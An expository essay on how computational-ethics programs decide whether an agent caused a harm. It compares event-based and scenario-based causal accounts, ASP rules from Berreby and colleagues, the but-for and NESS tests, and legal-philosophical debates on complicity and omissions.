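# Causation and responsibility in computational ethics: event-based and scenario-based accounts of who caused a harm

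## What it takes to say that an agent caused a harm

Computational ethics, or machine ethics, is the formal modelling of ethical reasoning in computer programs. A typical program takes a description of a situation, the actions open to the agents in it and one or more ethical principles, and works out which actions are permissible. Most of the principles that researchers have formalised refer to what an action brings about, so the program must also determine whether a given action caused a given harm. It must do the same when it judges another agent's past conduct. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of causation but have not agreed on one.

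Event-based accounts trace the actual chain of preconditions and effects from the action to the harm. Scenario-based accounts compare what happened with what would or could have happened had the agents chosen otherwise. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) combines both in one logic program, which first traces the chain and then uses the comparison to examine its links.

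### Particular events and general laws

Both accounts concern actual causation, which relates particular occurrences, such as a discharge from one factory and the water shortage it caused in one village. General causal laws relate kinds of event. In an example from Berreby and colleagues, "Speeding causes accidents" is a general claim, while the claim that Caitlyn's speeding caused her accident today is one of actual causation. *Éthique et causalité*, a conference talk by Bourgne (2023), adds that general laws are used for prediction, while a finding of actual causation explains something that has already happened.

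The legal scholar Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, describes an instance of actual causation as a causal law whose conditions are all met on a particular occasion. The generalisation that a blow to the nose often makes it bleed names only some of those conditions. Anyone who claims that a particular blow caused a nosebleed is also claiming that the other conditions were met: the blow was hard enough, the nose was fragile enough, and nothing else was about to make it bleed anyway.

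Raising the probability of a harm is therefore different from causing it. Wright illustrates this with *Weeks v. McNulty*, an 1898 Tennessee case. McNulty ran a hotel without the fire escapes that a statute required, and Weeks, a guest, died there in a fire. The evidence showed that Weeks would not have tried to use a fire escape even if one had been there, and the court found McNulty not liable. McNulty's neglect had endangered every guest, including Weeks, but it did not contribute to Weeks's death.

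### Causing a harm and answering for it

A storm can cause a flood without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* treats moral responsibility as depending on whether a person stands in the right relation to her actions for others to hold her accountable for them. Causing an outcome does not settle whether she stands in that relation. Legal liability differs from both causation and moral responsibility because it concerns the burdens that the law imposes. For example, an employer may have to pay for a harm that an employee caused.

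For a finer division, researchers in computational ethics have turned to the philosopher Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011), which distinguishes six concepts that all go by the name "responsibility". A shipwreck illustrates most of them. The captain's role responsibility consists of the duties that come with the post. Causal responsibility is the link between one event and another, and the storm may have it as well as the captain. We ascribe outcome responsibility when we hold him to account for the sinking. Capacity responsibility covers the abilities he needs to be fairly held responsible, such as rational thought and choice. Virtue responsibility describes his character (a responsible captain is a diligent one), and liability responsibility covers the punishment or compensation he may owe.

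The scheme is useful because it shows how these kinds of responsibility depend on one another, which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) summarises. Outcome responsibility comes from causal and role responsibility together. Causation is never enough alone, because any outcome has many causes and we need a reason, usually a duty, to single one out. Capacity limits both causal and role responsibility. Liability follows from outcome responsibility and virtue. Lagnado and Gerstenberg apply the scheme to Katie, who did not vote in a poll that ended in a tie. How far her not voting caused the tie is a question about the past, whereas her duties as a potential voter concern what others could expect of her.

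Wright draws a similar distinction in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. He divides the decision about responsibility into three inquiries. The tortious-conduct inquiry determines whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, for instance by acting negligently. The actual-causation inquiry determines whether the wrongful aspect of that conduct contributed to the injury. The proximate-cause inquiry determines whether any principles excuse the defendant even though she wrongfully caused the harm. Wright regards the proximate-cause inquiry, despite its name, as no more causal than the tortious-conduct inquiry. In his view, only the actual-causation inquiry is purely a question of fact.

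Wright thinks ordinary language hides this, because people who speak of "the cause" of an accident usually mean the responsible cause, out of many. In the nursery rhyme, a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. An economist whom Wright criticises had called it absurd to say that the missing nail caused the fall. Wright answers that it would be absurd to deny it, since the kingdom would have stood if the nail had been there. The nail's absence was therefore *a* cause, and whether anyone should treat it as the significant or responsible one is a separate question.

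Not all lawyers accept the line Wright draws between the factual part of causation and judgments about responsibility. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in experimental jurisprudence, describes an old dispute between formalists, who think proximate cause is an objective fact about the world, and realists, who think it is a disguised judgment about responsibility. Wright sides with the realists on this point. His attempt to isolate a factual core has still been very influential, and Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called it the most successful recent work in the area.

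Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, take the actual-causation inquiry as the model for what a program should compute. There is a practical reason for this as well as a philosophical one. If the causal finding already included judgments of blame, an ethical principle that took the finding as input would count those judgments twice, and replacing one principle with another would require redoing the causal analysis.

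### Why a program needs a causal model

Many earlier systems worked without any causal inquiry. They mostly dealt with thought experiments, especially the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In it, a trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

A program can represent the trolley problem by building the deaths into the actions, so that "pull the lever" directly causes one death and "do nothing" directly causes five. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this distorts the ethical assessment, because it makes pulling a lever the same kind of act as shooting somebody. Some principles, including the doctrine of double effect, depend on whether an action is bad in itself, and under this encoding the answer depends on how the programmer defined the action.

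Other programmers compare the state of the world at the start with its state at the end and attribute every change to the action in between. This avoids treating the lever as intrinsically deadly. But if a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley diverts, that person is alive in the initial state and dead in the final one, so the method attributes the death to whoever stood at the lever. The method fails as soon as somebody else can act, but it gives correct answers with one agent, one action and a certain outcome, which is presumably why it looked adequate for so long.

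Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) made a related complaint in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* about a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. The program covers the lever case and a variant in which the agent pushes a man in front of the trolley. The programmers had labelled the killing as intentional in the pushing case and unintentional in the lever case, and a rule against intentional killing then produced the expected verdicts. They had therefore drawn the moral distinction themselves before the program ran, and every new case required a new program.

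Both papers propose to remedy this by describing how the situation develops. In such a description, pulling the lever changes only the trolley's course. The trolley's movement along the side track leads to a collision, the collision kills, and the program has to derive the connection between the lever and the death.

### The but-for test and where it fails

The obvious causal test is the courts' but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred without the act. In *Weeks v. McNulty*, for example, the absence of fire escapes was not a cause of Weeks's death because he would have died with or without them. Robertson (2009) argues that the test is fully satisfactory in most cases. He also points out that the injury and the candidate cause must both be specified before the test can be applied, and the choice matters. McNulty's failure to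 install fire escapes fails the test, while his renting a room to Weeks presumably passes it, but there was nothing wrongful in renting the room. So the inquiry into conduct determines what the causal test is applied to, even if norms play no part in the test itself.

The but-for test fails when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose that Karim and Lena, acting independently, shoot a man at the same instant, and that either bullet would have killed him. If either had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed him, so by this test neither shot caused his death. The test gives this result because it removes one act and holds everything else fixed, including the other fatal shot. If neither had fired, the man would have lived, so the two shots together pass the test although neither passes alone.

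Such cases are called overdetermination and take two forms. In duplicative causation, two or more sufficient causes take effect together, as the simultaneous bullets do. In preemption, one sufficient cause takes effect before another that would have produced the same harm. If Karim's bullet kills the man a moment before Lena's hits him, Karim's shot preempts hers. Under the but-for test, again, neither shot counts as a cause. This is correct for Lena's shot, because the man was already dead, but wrong for Karim's, which killed him.

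Wright draws the same distinction with two fires, each large enough to destroy a house. If one arrives first and burns the house down, it alone is a cause. If they merge and burn it down together, both are causes. Wright reports that a person who wrongfully started a fire that was a cause is normally liable, but not if nobody was responsible for the other fire, since the owner would then have lost the house without any wrongdoing. The origin of the other fire can therefore change whether that person is liable, but not whether their fire was a cause.

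Sarmiento and colleagues consider such cases common, and mention pollution, suicide and economic loss, while the legal economists whom Wright criticises call them rare. Wright replaces the but-for test with the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

### A light switch in logic

To derive causal links, a program needs a language for describing situations that change. The accounts considered here use action languages, which describe a world through its states and the events that alter them. In an example that expands on Sarmiento and colleagues' sketch of a light switch, Ana is in a room where the light is off and the electrical circuit is defective.

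A fluent is a statement whose truth can change over time, such as "the light is on" or "the circuit is defective". Each event has preconditions, the fluents that must hold for it to occur, and effects, the fluents that it makes true or false. Pressing the switch has the precondition that the light is off and the effect that the light is on. Because this is an action, Ana must also choose to perform it. The outbreak of a fire is an automatic event, which occurs whenever its preconditions hold, without any agent choosing it. Its preconditions are that the light is on and the circuit is defective. Its effects are that the room is burning and that the light is off again, because the wiring melts.

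Ana presses the switch at time 1. At time 2 the light is on, and the circuit is still defective because most fluents keep their value until an event changes it. These are the two preconditions of the fire, so it breaks out, and at time 3 the room is burning and dark. The description of pressing a switch doesn't need to include starting a fire, so the same description applies in a room with sound wiring, where pressing the switch only turns on the light.

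Berreby and colleagues write such descriptions in Answer Set Programming (ASP), a form of logic programming whose solver computes the sets of facts consistent with given rules. Each of these sets is an answer set. One of their rules, slightly shortened, runs:

`holds(S,F,T+1) :- occurs(S,E,T), effect(E,F).`

The sign `:-` means "if". In scenario S, fluent F holds at the next moment if some event E occurs now and has F among its effects. ASP also allows rules that draw a conclusion from the absence of information. Such rules make fluents persist. For example, the light stays on unless some event turns it off. More information can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion. This suits reasoning about responsibility, where an extenuating circumstance may change the verdict.

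S is the scenario, a complete set of performed actions from which the model derives everything else that happens. Every action in the set must be able to occur. A set in which Ana presses the switch at time 1 and again at time 2 is not a scenario, because the light is already on at time 2. Choices have no preconditions in the model. The programmer either supplies them or leaves them open, and if they are open, the solver returns one answer set for each possible scenario. If Ana's only choice is at time 1, it returns two answer sets, one with a fire and one without.

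A group at Sorbonne University in Paris developed this approach. Its 2015 paper introduced automatic events and a first causal model for the trolley problem. A 2017 paper presented a modular framework for ethical principles, and the 2018 paper added omissions and the comparison of scenarios. Another paper followed in 2021. In 2022, Sarmiento and colleagues replaced the definition of causation with a formal version of the NESS test. Bourgne presented the resulting design, which has separate layers for action, causality and ethics, in a 2023 talk.

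We can now say exactly what chain of events led from Ana's act to the fire, and what would have happened if she or anyone else had chosen otherwise. In the room as described, both answers identify her press as a cause, since it led to the fire through the light and the faulty circuit, and without it there would have been no fire. Adding a timer that switches the light on at time 2 if it is still off changes only the second answer. The chain from Ana's press to the fire is the same, but without her press the fire would still have happened, one step later. A program that only traces the chain therefore treats the two rooms alike, while one that uses only the but-for comparison gives the result that Ana did not cause the fire in the room with the timer, even though her press set it off.

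## Event-based causation: tracing preconditions and effects

A program finds the chain from Ana's press to the fire in two stages. It first uses the preconditions and effects of events to work out, step by step, what happens in the scenario. It then uses the same preconditions and effects to link the events that occurred. Berreby and colleagues give rules for both stages.

### How the action model runs

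The rules for the first stage come from the Event Calculus, a logic-programming framework for reasoning about the effects of events. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986, and programmers first used it for databases. In their 2015 paper, Berreby and colleagues preferred it to structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. They preferred it because structural causal models handle counterfactual dependence well but do not distinguish a condition that holds from a change that happens. The Event Calculus has separate rules for fluents, which are conditions that hold, and for events.

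Time runs in whole numbers. Besides the rule by which an event makes a fluent true at the next moment, the model has one that makes fluents persist. Shortened, like the rules below, by leaving out the scenario S and a few technical conditions, it runs:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not nonInertial(F), not ended(F,T).
```

The condition `ended(F,T)` stands for a count, in the original rule, that checks whether any event at time T makes F false. So if F is true now, it stays true at the next moment unless an event ends it. The exception is non-inertial fluents, which hold for only one step. In the 2015 trolley program, the train's position is non-inertial because the train spends one step on each section of track. If its position persisted like other fluents, the program would still place the train on every section it had already passed.

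An event has to meet several conditions before it occurs. It is complete when all its preconditions hold. An automatic event is possible as soon as it is complete, whereas an action is possible only if an agent also performs it:

```
possible(E,T) :- complete(E,T), not action(E).
possible(A,T) :- complete(A,T), performs(A,T), action(A).
occurs(E,T)   :- possible(E,T), not overtaken(E,T).
```

The predicate `performs` represents the agent's choice. (Berreby and colleagues later adjust the rule for completeness to allow for omissions.) Under the last rule, one event overtakes another if both are possible at the same moment and the programmer has given it priority. For example, when the train reaches a section where somebody is standing, it could continue or crash. The crash has priority, so it occurs and the train stops.

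The programmer has to think of these priorities and can easily miss one. In the output that Berreby and colleagues printed for the lever case in 2015, the switch diverts the train at time 0, but the train also continues along the main track because no printed rule gives the switch priority over the run. The train is therefore on both tracks at time 1. Another event then overtakes its next move along the main track, and because its position is non-inertial, the train disappears from that track. The mistake does not affect the verdict in this case, but in another case the duplicate train could easily hit somebody.

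### Four relations between events

Berreby and colleagues classify causal relations by direction and strength. A relation is supporting if the earlier event helps to make the outcome happen, and opposing if the earlier event helps to prevent it. A relation is strong if the causal chain ends in an automatic event, and weak if it ends in a volition, meaning an agent's action or omission.

| | Strong: ends in an automatic event | Weak: ends in a volition |
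|---|---|---|
| Supporting | causes | enables |
| Opposing | prevents | excludes |

Whether a causal relation is "strong" or "weak" depends on whether the affected event is automatic or a volition, not on how much the first event contributed. An automatic event needs only its preconditions, while a volition also needs somebody to choose it. Berreby and colleagues hold that we may be fully responsible for our own actions and the automatic events they cause, but not fully causally responsible for what other people choose, although the law might sometimes treat us as such. The kind of event that starts the chain does not affect the classification, since actions, omissions and automatic events can all cause, enable, prevent or exclude other events.

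Definition 3.1 builds up causing from small links. An event causes a fluent if it initiates the fluent and both obtain, meaning that the event occurs and the fluent holds. A fluent causes an automatic event if it is a precondition of that event and both obtain. An event causes an automatic event if it causes a fluent that causes the automatic event. In ASP:

```
r(causes,E,T,F) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
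r(causes,F,T,U) :- holds(F,T), prec(F,U), occurs(U,T), auto(U).
```

Here `r` stands for "relation", E for an event, F for a fluent and U for an automatic event. In Ana's room, pressing the switch causes the light to be on, and the light being on causes the fire. The defective circuit also causes the fire. If an electrician damaged the circuit, both he and Ana caused the fire, because the definition does not separate causes from background conditions. Berreby and colleagues make this choice openly. If Caitlyn crashes while speeding, they count her speeding, her car's horsepower and the existence of the road as causes.

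Definition 3.2 does the same for enabling. A fluent enables a volition if it is a precondition of the volition and both obtain, and an event enables a volition if it causes a fluent that enables it. Giving an alcoholic a cocktail enables him to drink it, for example. A third rule joins the links into chains:

```
r(R,E1,T1,E2) :- r(causes,E1,T1,C), r(R,C,T2,E2), T2>T1, posRel(R).
```

If E1 causes C, and C later stands in relation R to E2, then E1 also stands in relation R to E2. An event that starts a chain of automatic events therefore causes every event in the chain, however long it is. If the last event in the chain gives someone an opportunity to act, the event that started the chain enables that person's action. The label `posRel` covers both causing and enabling.

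According to the paper's text, if one event causes a second, and the second prevents or excludes something, then the first also prevents or excludes it. The printed rule omits both cases. Suppose a guard presses an alarm button, the alarm sets off the sprinklers, and the water puts out a fire that would have blown up a gas tank. The guard prevented the explosion according to the text, but a program running the printed rules would credit only the sprinklers with preventing it.

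A less obvious fault is that neither the chain rule nor the definition requires a condition to last from the event that caused it until the harm. Suppose Ana turns the light on and off again while the wiring is still sound. A year later the wiring has decayed, Ben turns the light on, and the room burns. Ana's press caused the fluent "the light is on", and that fluent later caused the fire, so under the rule as printed, Ana's press caused the fire. Requiring the light to have stayed on in between would be a small repair. Without it, the program's output can assign blame to people for conditions that ended long before the harm.

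### Why an empty road matters for prevention

To say that an event prevented a collision, we need to know whether the collision would have happened without it. One way to find out is to run a second scenario without the event and compare the two. In 2015, Berreby and colleagues instead used preconditions to determine what an event prevented, because each scenario was a separate answer set and comparing them took extra processing outside the program.

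Definition 3.3 in the 2018 paper gives three conditions. An event E prevents an automatic event U if E terminates a precondition of U, or of another automatic event that would have caused U; if all the other preconditions of U hold; and if U does not occur. These are the main rules:

```
hyp(F1,F2) :- prec(F1,U), effect(U,F2), auto(U).
transTerm(E,F,T)  :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,neg(F)).
transTerm(E,F2,T) :- transTerm(E,F1,T), hyp(F1,F2).
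r(prevents,E,T,U) :- transTerm(E,F,T), prec(F,U),
                     relevant(E,T,U), not canArise(U), auto(U).
```

The predicate `hyp` means that one fluent would lead to another through some automatic event, whether or not it has done so in this scenario. These hypothetical links can form chains. An event "transterminates" a fluent if it ends that fluent directly or ends something that would have led to it. When the switch takes the trolley off the start of the main track, it transterminates the trolley's presence on every later section, including the one where the five people are. Under the last rule, an event E prevents an event U if E transterminates a precondition of U, E was relevant to U, and U never occurs.

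Relevance corresponds to the second condition in the definition. Suppose a collision has two preconditions, that the car is moving and that somebody is in its path. A driver who brakes on an empty road removes the first precondition, but we would not say that she prevented a collision. The program checks whether any other precondition was missing. On the empty road nobody is in the car's path, so it classes the braking as irrelevant. If a child was standing there, the braking prevented the collision.

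The check ignores any precondition that the event itself removed. Without this exception, a barrier that simultaneously stops the car and holds the child back would count as preventing nothing, because when the program examined either precondition, the other would be missing.

The second condition substitutes for the but-for test. If everything else needed for the collision was in place, the collision would have happened without the braking. The event-based account of prevention therefore already depends on a possibility that was not realised, but this possibility follows from general causal laws, so the account does not need a second scenario.

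This shortcut works less well when timing matters, because the rule for relevance is satisfied if the other preconditions hold at even one moment after the event. Suppose the program models a road section by section, as it does the trolley's track, and a driver stops at noon just short of a crossing. A child walks over the crossing that evening. Only the car is then missing for a collision, so under the printed rules the driver counts as having prevented one, even though she would have passed the crossing hours before the child arrived. Comparing this with the scenario in which she drove on would reveal the error.

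Excluding, in Definition 3.4, works the same way except that its outcome is a volition. An event excludes a volition if it removes a precondition of the volition, or of an automatic event that would have enabled the volition, while the other preconditions hold and the volition never becomes complete. When a nurse locks a medicine cabinet, she excludes a patient's taking the pills. She also excludes his *refraining* from taking them, since he no longer has a choice to make. If the cabinet is open and he leaves the pills alone, nothing has excluded either volition.

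### John, Pat and Sam

The program's output at the end of the second stage is the causal trace of the scenario, which contains every relation between two events that follows from the rules. Berreby and colleagues illustrate the difference between causing and enabling with a short case. John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat harms Sam. They conclude that John enables Pat's action and that Pat causes the harm. They do not write the case out in their rules, but a small encoding with three events is enough:

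- *Tell* is John's action. Its preconditions are that John knows where Sam is and Pat does not. Its effect is that Pat knows.
- *Attack* is Pat's action. Its preconditions are that Pat knows where Sam is and that nobody has struck Sam yet. Its effect is that Sam has taken a blow.
- *Injury* is an automatic event. Its preconditions are that Sam has taken a blow and is not yet injured. Its effect is that he is injured.

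The harm has to be an automatic event, because only automatic events have causes in this model. John performs *tell* at time 1 and Pat performs *attack* at time 2.

| Time | Newly true | What occurs | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (initially, John knows where Sam is) | *tell* | complete, and John performs it |
| 2 | Pat knows where Sam is | *attack* | complete, and Pat performs it |
| 3 | Sam has taken a blow | *injury* | complete, and automatic |
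| 4 | Sam is injured | nothing | |

John's telling causes the fluent "Pat knows where Sam is". That fluent is a precondition of the attack, which is an action, so the fluent enables the attack, and the chain rule gives the result that John's telling enables it too. Pat's attack causes the fluent "Sam has taken a blow", which causes the injury, so the attack causes the injury. The causal trace consists of two facts:

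```
r(enables,tell,1,attack)
r(causes,attack,2,injury)
```

No third fact connects *tell* to *injury*. The chain rule can extend a chain only if the first link is causal. John's telling causes Pat's knowledge, which leads to no automatic event. It enables the attack but does not cause it, so the rule cannot extend the chain from the attack to the injury. The program therefore records no relation between John and Sam's injury.

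Berreby and colleagues deliberately did not give enabling this power, because they thought doing so would commit them to a further philosophical position. For example, they ask whether the relation between an event that enables an action and a second event that the action prevents is plain prevention or needs its own concept.

A year earlier, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) had made the opposite choice in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, using a single relation of consequence that ran through both actions and automatic events. Under those rules, Pat's attack is a consequence of John's telling and the injury is a consequence of the attack, so the injury is also a consequence of John's telling.

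We can test whether the later result is acceptable by replacing Pat with a machine that strikes any location entered into it, and having John enter Sam's. The preconditions and effects are the same as before, but the attack is now an automatic event, so John causes the injury. The difference makes sense because Pat could have declined and the machine could not. But the program relies on the programmer to decide which events are actions, and this is hard to decide for a machine that weighs its options before it strikes. Berreby and colleagues describe an agent broadly, as an entity with the power to act, which does not settle whether such a machine's strike is an action.

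A second difficulty is that enabling covers too many people. Suppose Pat can attack only if Sam is in the park, and Sam walked there that morning. By walking there, Sam supplied a precondition of the attack, just as John did by informing Pat, so Sam enabled the attack on himself. John, the informer, and Sam, the victim, have the same relation to Pat's attack in the trace.

The missing link also affects the later scenario tests. John's telling would pass the but-for test, because if he had kept quiet, Pat would not have known where to find Sam and there would have been no injury. But to save computation, Berreby and colleagues apply these tests only to pairs of events that are already related in the causal trace. John's telling and the injury are not related in the trace, so the program never tests them.

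The trace still contains both links, and a programmer can write an ethical principle that joins them. But a principle that forbids only actions that cause harm will permit John's act of telling.

### Does enabling another's wrong amount to causing the harm?

Criminal lawyers call John's position complicity. Pat is the principal, who commits the wrong, and John is the accomplice, who helps him. If John knew what Pat intended, most of us would want to hold John responsible for something, but whether he caused Sam's injury is disputed.

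Berreby and colleagues write that the legal philosopher Michael Moore, along with Hart and Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* is a standard work, denies that a person causes an evil merely by enabling somebody else to cause it. On the other side of the dispute they place the legal philosopher Gardner, who holds that complicity in a wrong is a cause of it.

The description fits Hart and Honoré fairly well. They treat free, deliberate human action as special among the conditions of an event, so Pat's decision to attack separates John's telling from the injury in a way that a gust of wind would not. Without the chain from enabling to causing, the program gives much the same result.

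It does not fit Moore's view. In *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability* (2007), he lists "bad reasons" for thinking that an accomplice's liability is not causal. One is that the principal's action is an intervening cause, which is the same argument that would keep John from having caused the injury. Another is that an accomplice's help is often unnecessary, as it would be if Pat could have found Sam by himself. *Do We Need a Doctrine of Complicity?* (2016) attributes to Moore's later book the claim that criminal law could do without a doctrine of complicity once we understand causation properly, because every accomplice who deserves to be held responsible could be held responsible for causing the harm. The chapter argues instead that some cases of coordination still require the doctrine.

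Gardner, in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008), sets out where the two of them part. Both reject the but-for test. Moore also holds that causing is transitive, which means that if x causes y and y causes z, then x causes z. Applied to John, this makes for a short argument:

1. Pat commits a wrong by causing Sam's injury.
2. John causes Pat to cause the injury.
3. If causing is transitive, John causes the injury too.
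4. Other things being equal, John has then committed the same wrong as Pat, and we do not need a separate category of accomplices.

Moore accepts that causing is transitive but doubts whether the second step is true of every accomplice. On Gardner's reading, Moore thinks that those who aid a wrong often, but not always, cause it. Gardner rejects the transitivity of causing and instead accepts the weaker principle that if x contributes causally to y, and y to z, then x contributes causally to z. Causing a harm is only one way to contribute to it. Others include occasioning it or procuring somebody else to inflict it. John therefore contributes to Sam's injury, but indirectly, through Pat, and his wrong can differ from Pat's even though both end in the same injury.

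Moore's main objection to such a distinction is metaphysical: he thinks it makes sense only if Pat's choice is at least partly exempt from causal laws, so that the chain in some way starts afresh with him. He adds that there is no difference in kind between direct and indirect causes in the natural sciences, only causes that contribute more or less. Gardner answers that he needs no such exemption. On his view, each of us is directly responsible for our own actions and their results, and responsible for other people's actions only so far as they are among those results. He takes this difference to be part of acting for reasons, so we would not expect to find it by studying planets or enzymes, which do not.

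Gardner persuasively answers the charge that he must believe in uncaused choices, but it is less clear that his answer shows the difference between John and Pat to be *causal*. Someone could accept everything he says about reasons and still agree with Moore that it explains why we judge the two differently and has no bearing on how either is connected to the injury. This disagreement is awkward for a program that is supposed to settle causation before ethics.

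Berreby and colleagues offer one additional rule to represent Gardner's position:

```
r(causes,E,T1,U) :- r(enables,E,T1,I), r(causes,I,T2,U), T1<T2.
```

If an event enables a volition, and the volition later causes an automatic event, then the first event causes the automatic event. John's telling enables the attack and the attack causes the injury, so the trace now contains a third fact:

```
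r(causes,tell,1,injury)
```

John and Pat now have the same relation to the injury. Gardner wanted to avoid this conclusion, since he holds that a person can contribute to a harm through somebody else without causing it. The rule is closer to Moore's view but goes further, because it treats every case of enabling as causing. We could represent Gardner's view by replacing `causes` on the left of the rule with a new relation, say `contributes`, and adding rules that let contributions chain. The trace would then record that Pat caused the injury and John contributed to it.

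The rule also counts much more than John's telling as a cause of the injury. If Maya had told John where Sam was, she would have enabled his telling, which the rule treats as a cause, so she would have caused the injury too. Sam's walk to the park also counts as a cause. Calling these "contributors" instead of "causes" does not solve the problem, because the rule would still include all of them.

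The criminal law limits who counts as an accomplice by considering the person's state of mind. Moore reports the textbook rule that an accomplice must act with the purpose of helping the crime, and that knowing about it is not enough. Berreby and colleagues leave intention to future work, so their program cannot apply this limit. For now, the available causal relations either exclude John or include Maya and Sam along with him.

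### The same words in ordinary use

The four relations have everyday English names, but their meanings here are narrower. In *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent* (2009), Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling propose that "A causes B" means that there is a causal link from A to B. "A enables B" also means that A is necessary for B and that B has some other cause. "A prevents B" means that there is a link and that A makes B less likely. The theory can account for the results of four experiments on how people understand these verbs.

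On this theory, one thing can enable another without anyone making a choice. For example, a spark causes a fire and oxygen enables it. In the 2018 model both cause the fire, because a fire is an automatic event and only volitions can be enabled. The model therefore does not distinguish causes from enabling conditions for physical events. Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, observe that many theories in philosophy, law and psychology lack this distinction, although people make it readily in daily life.

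Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird's *Naive causality* defines causal words such as "allows" by the combinations of events that each leaves possible. Its list includes "A allows not-B" as well as "A allows B". Similarly, in the 2018 model, an event can enable a person to refrain from an action as well as to perform it.

Ordinary usage also has a word, "enable," for the relation missing between John and the injury. If Pat had no other way of finding Sam, John's telling Pat was necessary for the injury, which had another cause in Pat's attack. By Sloman and his colleagues' definition, John then enabled the injury itself, not only Pat's decision to attack.

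## Omissions as causes

All the causal chains traced so far begin with something that happened. People are also held responsible for omissions, such as failing to save a drowning child, and a program that traced only actions would miss these. Berreby and colleagues therefore added omissions to their model in 2018.

### How the model represents not acting

Every omission belongs to one particular action. If `act(ana,off)` is Ana's turning off the light, `omit(ana,off)` is her not turning it off. The omission occurs if the action's preconditions hold, no event with priority overtakes the action, and Ana does not perform it. If the light is already off, there is nothing for her to omit. Without the scenario S and some technical conditions, two of the main rules are:

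```
complete(omit(D,X),T) :- complete(act(D,X),T), not performs(act(D,X),T),
                         not overtaken(act(D,X),T).
effect(omit(D,X),F) :- effect(act(D,X),neg(F)).
```

D is the agent and X names the action. Under the second rule, the omission makes true whatever the action would have made false, and a matching rule covers the reverse case. Turning off the light makes "the light is on" false, so omitting to turn it off makes it true. The light was already on, so nothing in the simulated room changes, but the omission now counts as a cause of the light staying on.

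Suppose the light is on at time 1 and water is leaking into the wiring, which makes the circuit defective from time 2. Ana could turn the light off at time 1 but doesn't. At time 2 the light is still on and the circuit is defective, so both preconditions of the fire hold and the room burns. Her omission caused the light to be on at time 2, and the light caused the fire, so by the chain rule her omission caused the fire.

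A failure to rescue works in the same way. Eli pushes a child into a pond at time 1. Dana, the only swimmer nearby, could pull him out at time 2, which would make "the child is in the water" false. She stays on the bank, and at time 3 the child, now exhausted, drowns. Drowning is an automatic event with two preconditions, that the child is in the water and that he is exhausted. The trace contains:

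```
r(causes,act(eli,push),1,drown)
r(causes,omit(dana,rescue),2,drown)
```

If Dana had been tied to a tree, a precondition of the rescue would have been missing, so she would not have omitted it. If she had had her back to the pond, whether she omitted the rescue would depend on whether the programmer had made seeing the child a precondition.

Berreby and colleagues explain that an omission has causal effects but no operational ones, so it enters the causal trace without altering the state of the world. The printed rules do not distinguish the two kinds of effect, because both use the predicate `effect`. Suppose a second swimmer, Farid, stands by while Dana pulls the child out. Farid's omission has the effect that the child is in the water, and the rule by which events make fluents true applies to it. The child is therefore still in the water at time 3 and drowns because Farid did nothing,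 even though Dana pulled him out. A separate predicate for causal effects would fix this.

The paper avoids the problem by assuming that only one volition is possible at a time when it generates alternative scenarios. This assumption is hard to reconcile with its remark that a person who fails to act usually omits very many actions. A later paper from the same group, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), presents an action model with several agents and simultaneous actions, and claims that the model allows omission to be modelled precisely.

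Another rule makes an action impossible at the moment just after its omission, so the same omission cannot occur twice in a row. The model needs this rule because an omission inherits its action's priority over other events. If pulling the lever has priority over the trolley's next move, then not pulling it does too, and the trolley stays still for one step while the agent decides. If the agent could omit the action at every step, the trolley would never move. The drawback is that somebody who hesitates cannot act one moment later, even if nothing else prevents it. The action is possible again two moments after the omission, so a person who stands by a pond all afternoon omits the rescue at every other step.

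### Omissions as events

The causal rules link events through fluents, so an omission can start a chain only if it is an event. Berreby and colleagues treat omissions as events to compute with them, and do not defend this view as philosophy. But an omission seems to be the absence of an event. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, gives the example of Al Gore, whose failure to concede an election caused unnecessary grief but does not seem to have been an event.

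Tying each omission to an action is meant to avoid such "negative events". The program describes a positive event, conceding, and records that it was available but did not take place. This makes the omission definite enough to have effects. I doubt this approach removes the philosophical difficulty, since the program still lists `omit(gore,concede)` among the things that occurred.

The 2018 model also defines omissions more narrowly than McGrath does. She counts an alarm clock's not ringing as an omission that can make somebody late. In the model, only agents can omit things, so the clock's not ringing has to be represented as a fluent, "the alarm has not rung".

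### Who killed the plant?

Barry promises to water Alice's plant while she is away. He doesn't, and it dries up and dies. Most people would say that his not watering it caused its death. But the model gives the same result for everyone else who could have watered it:

1. Whenever an agent could perform an action and does not, an omission occurs.
2. An omission causes the conditions that the action would have removed.
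3. Each of Alice's neighbours could have watered the plant, and none did.
4. Watering would have removed the dryness that killed the plant.
5. Each neighbour's omission therefore caused the plant's death, exactly as Barry's did.

McGrath extends her example to Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice. If he had watered the plant, it would have lived. She concludes that either omissions never cause anything, or they cause far more than common sense allows.

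The 2018 model can exclude Carlos from the causes of the plant's death. If being near the plant is a precondition of watering it, he does not omit to water it. He does omit to travel there, but that omission only rules out his watering the plant and has no further link to its death. The neighbours with a watering can and a key are still among the causes.

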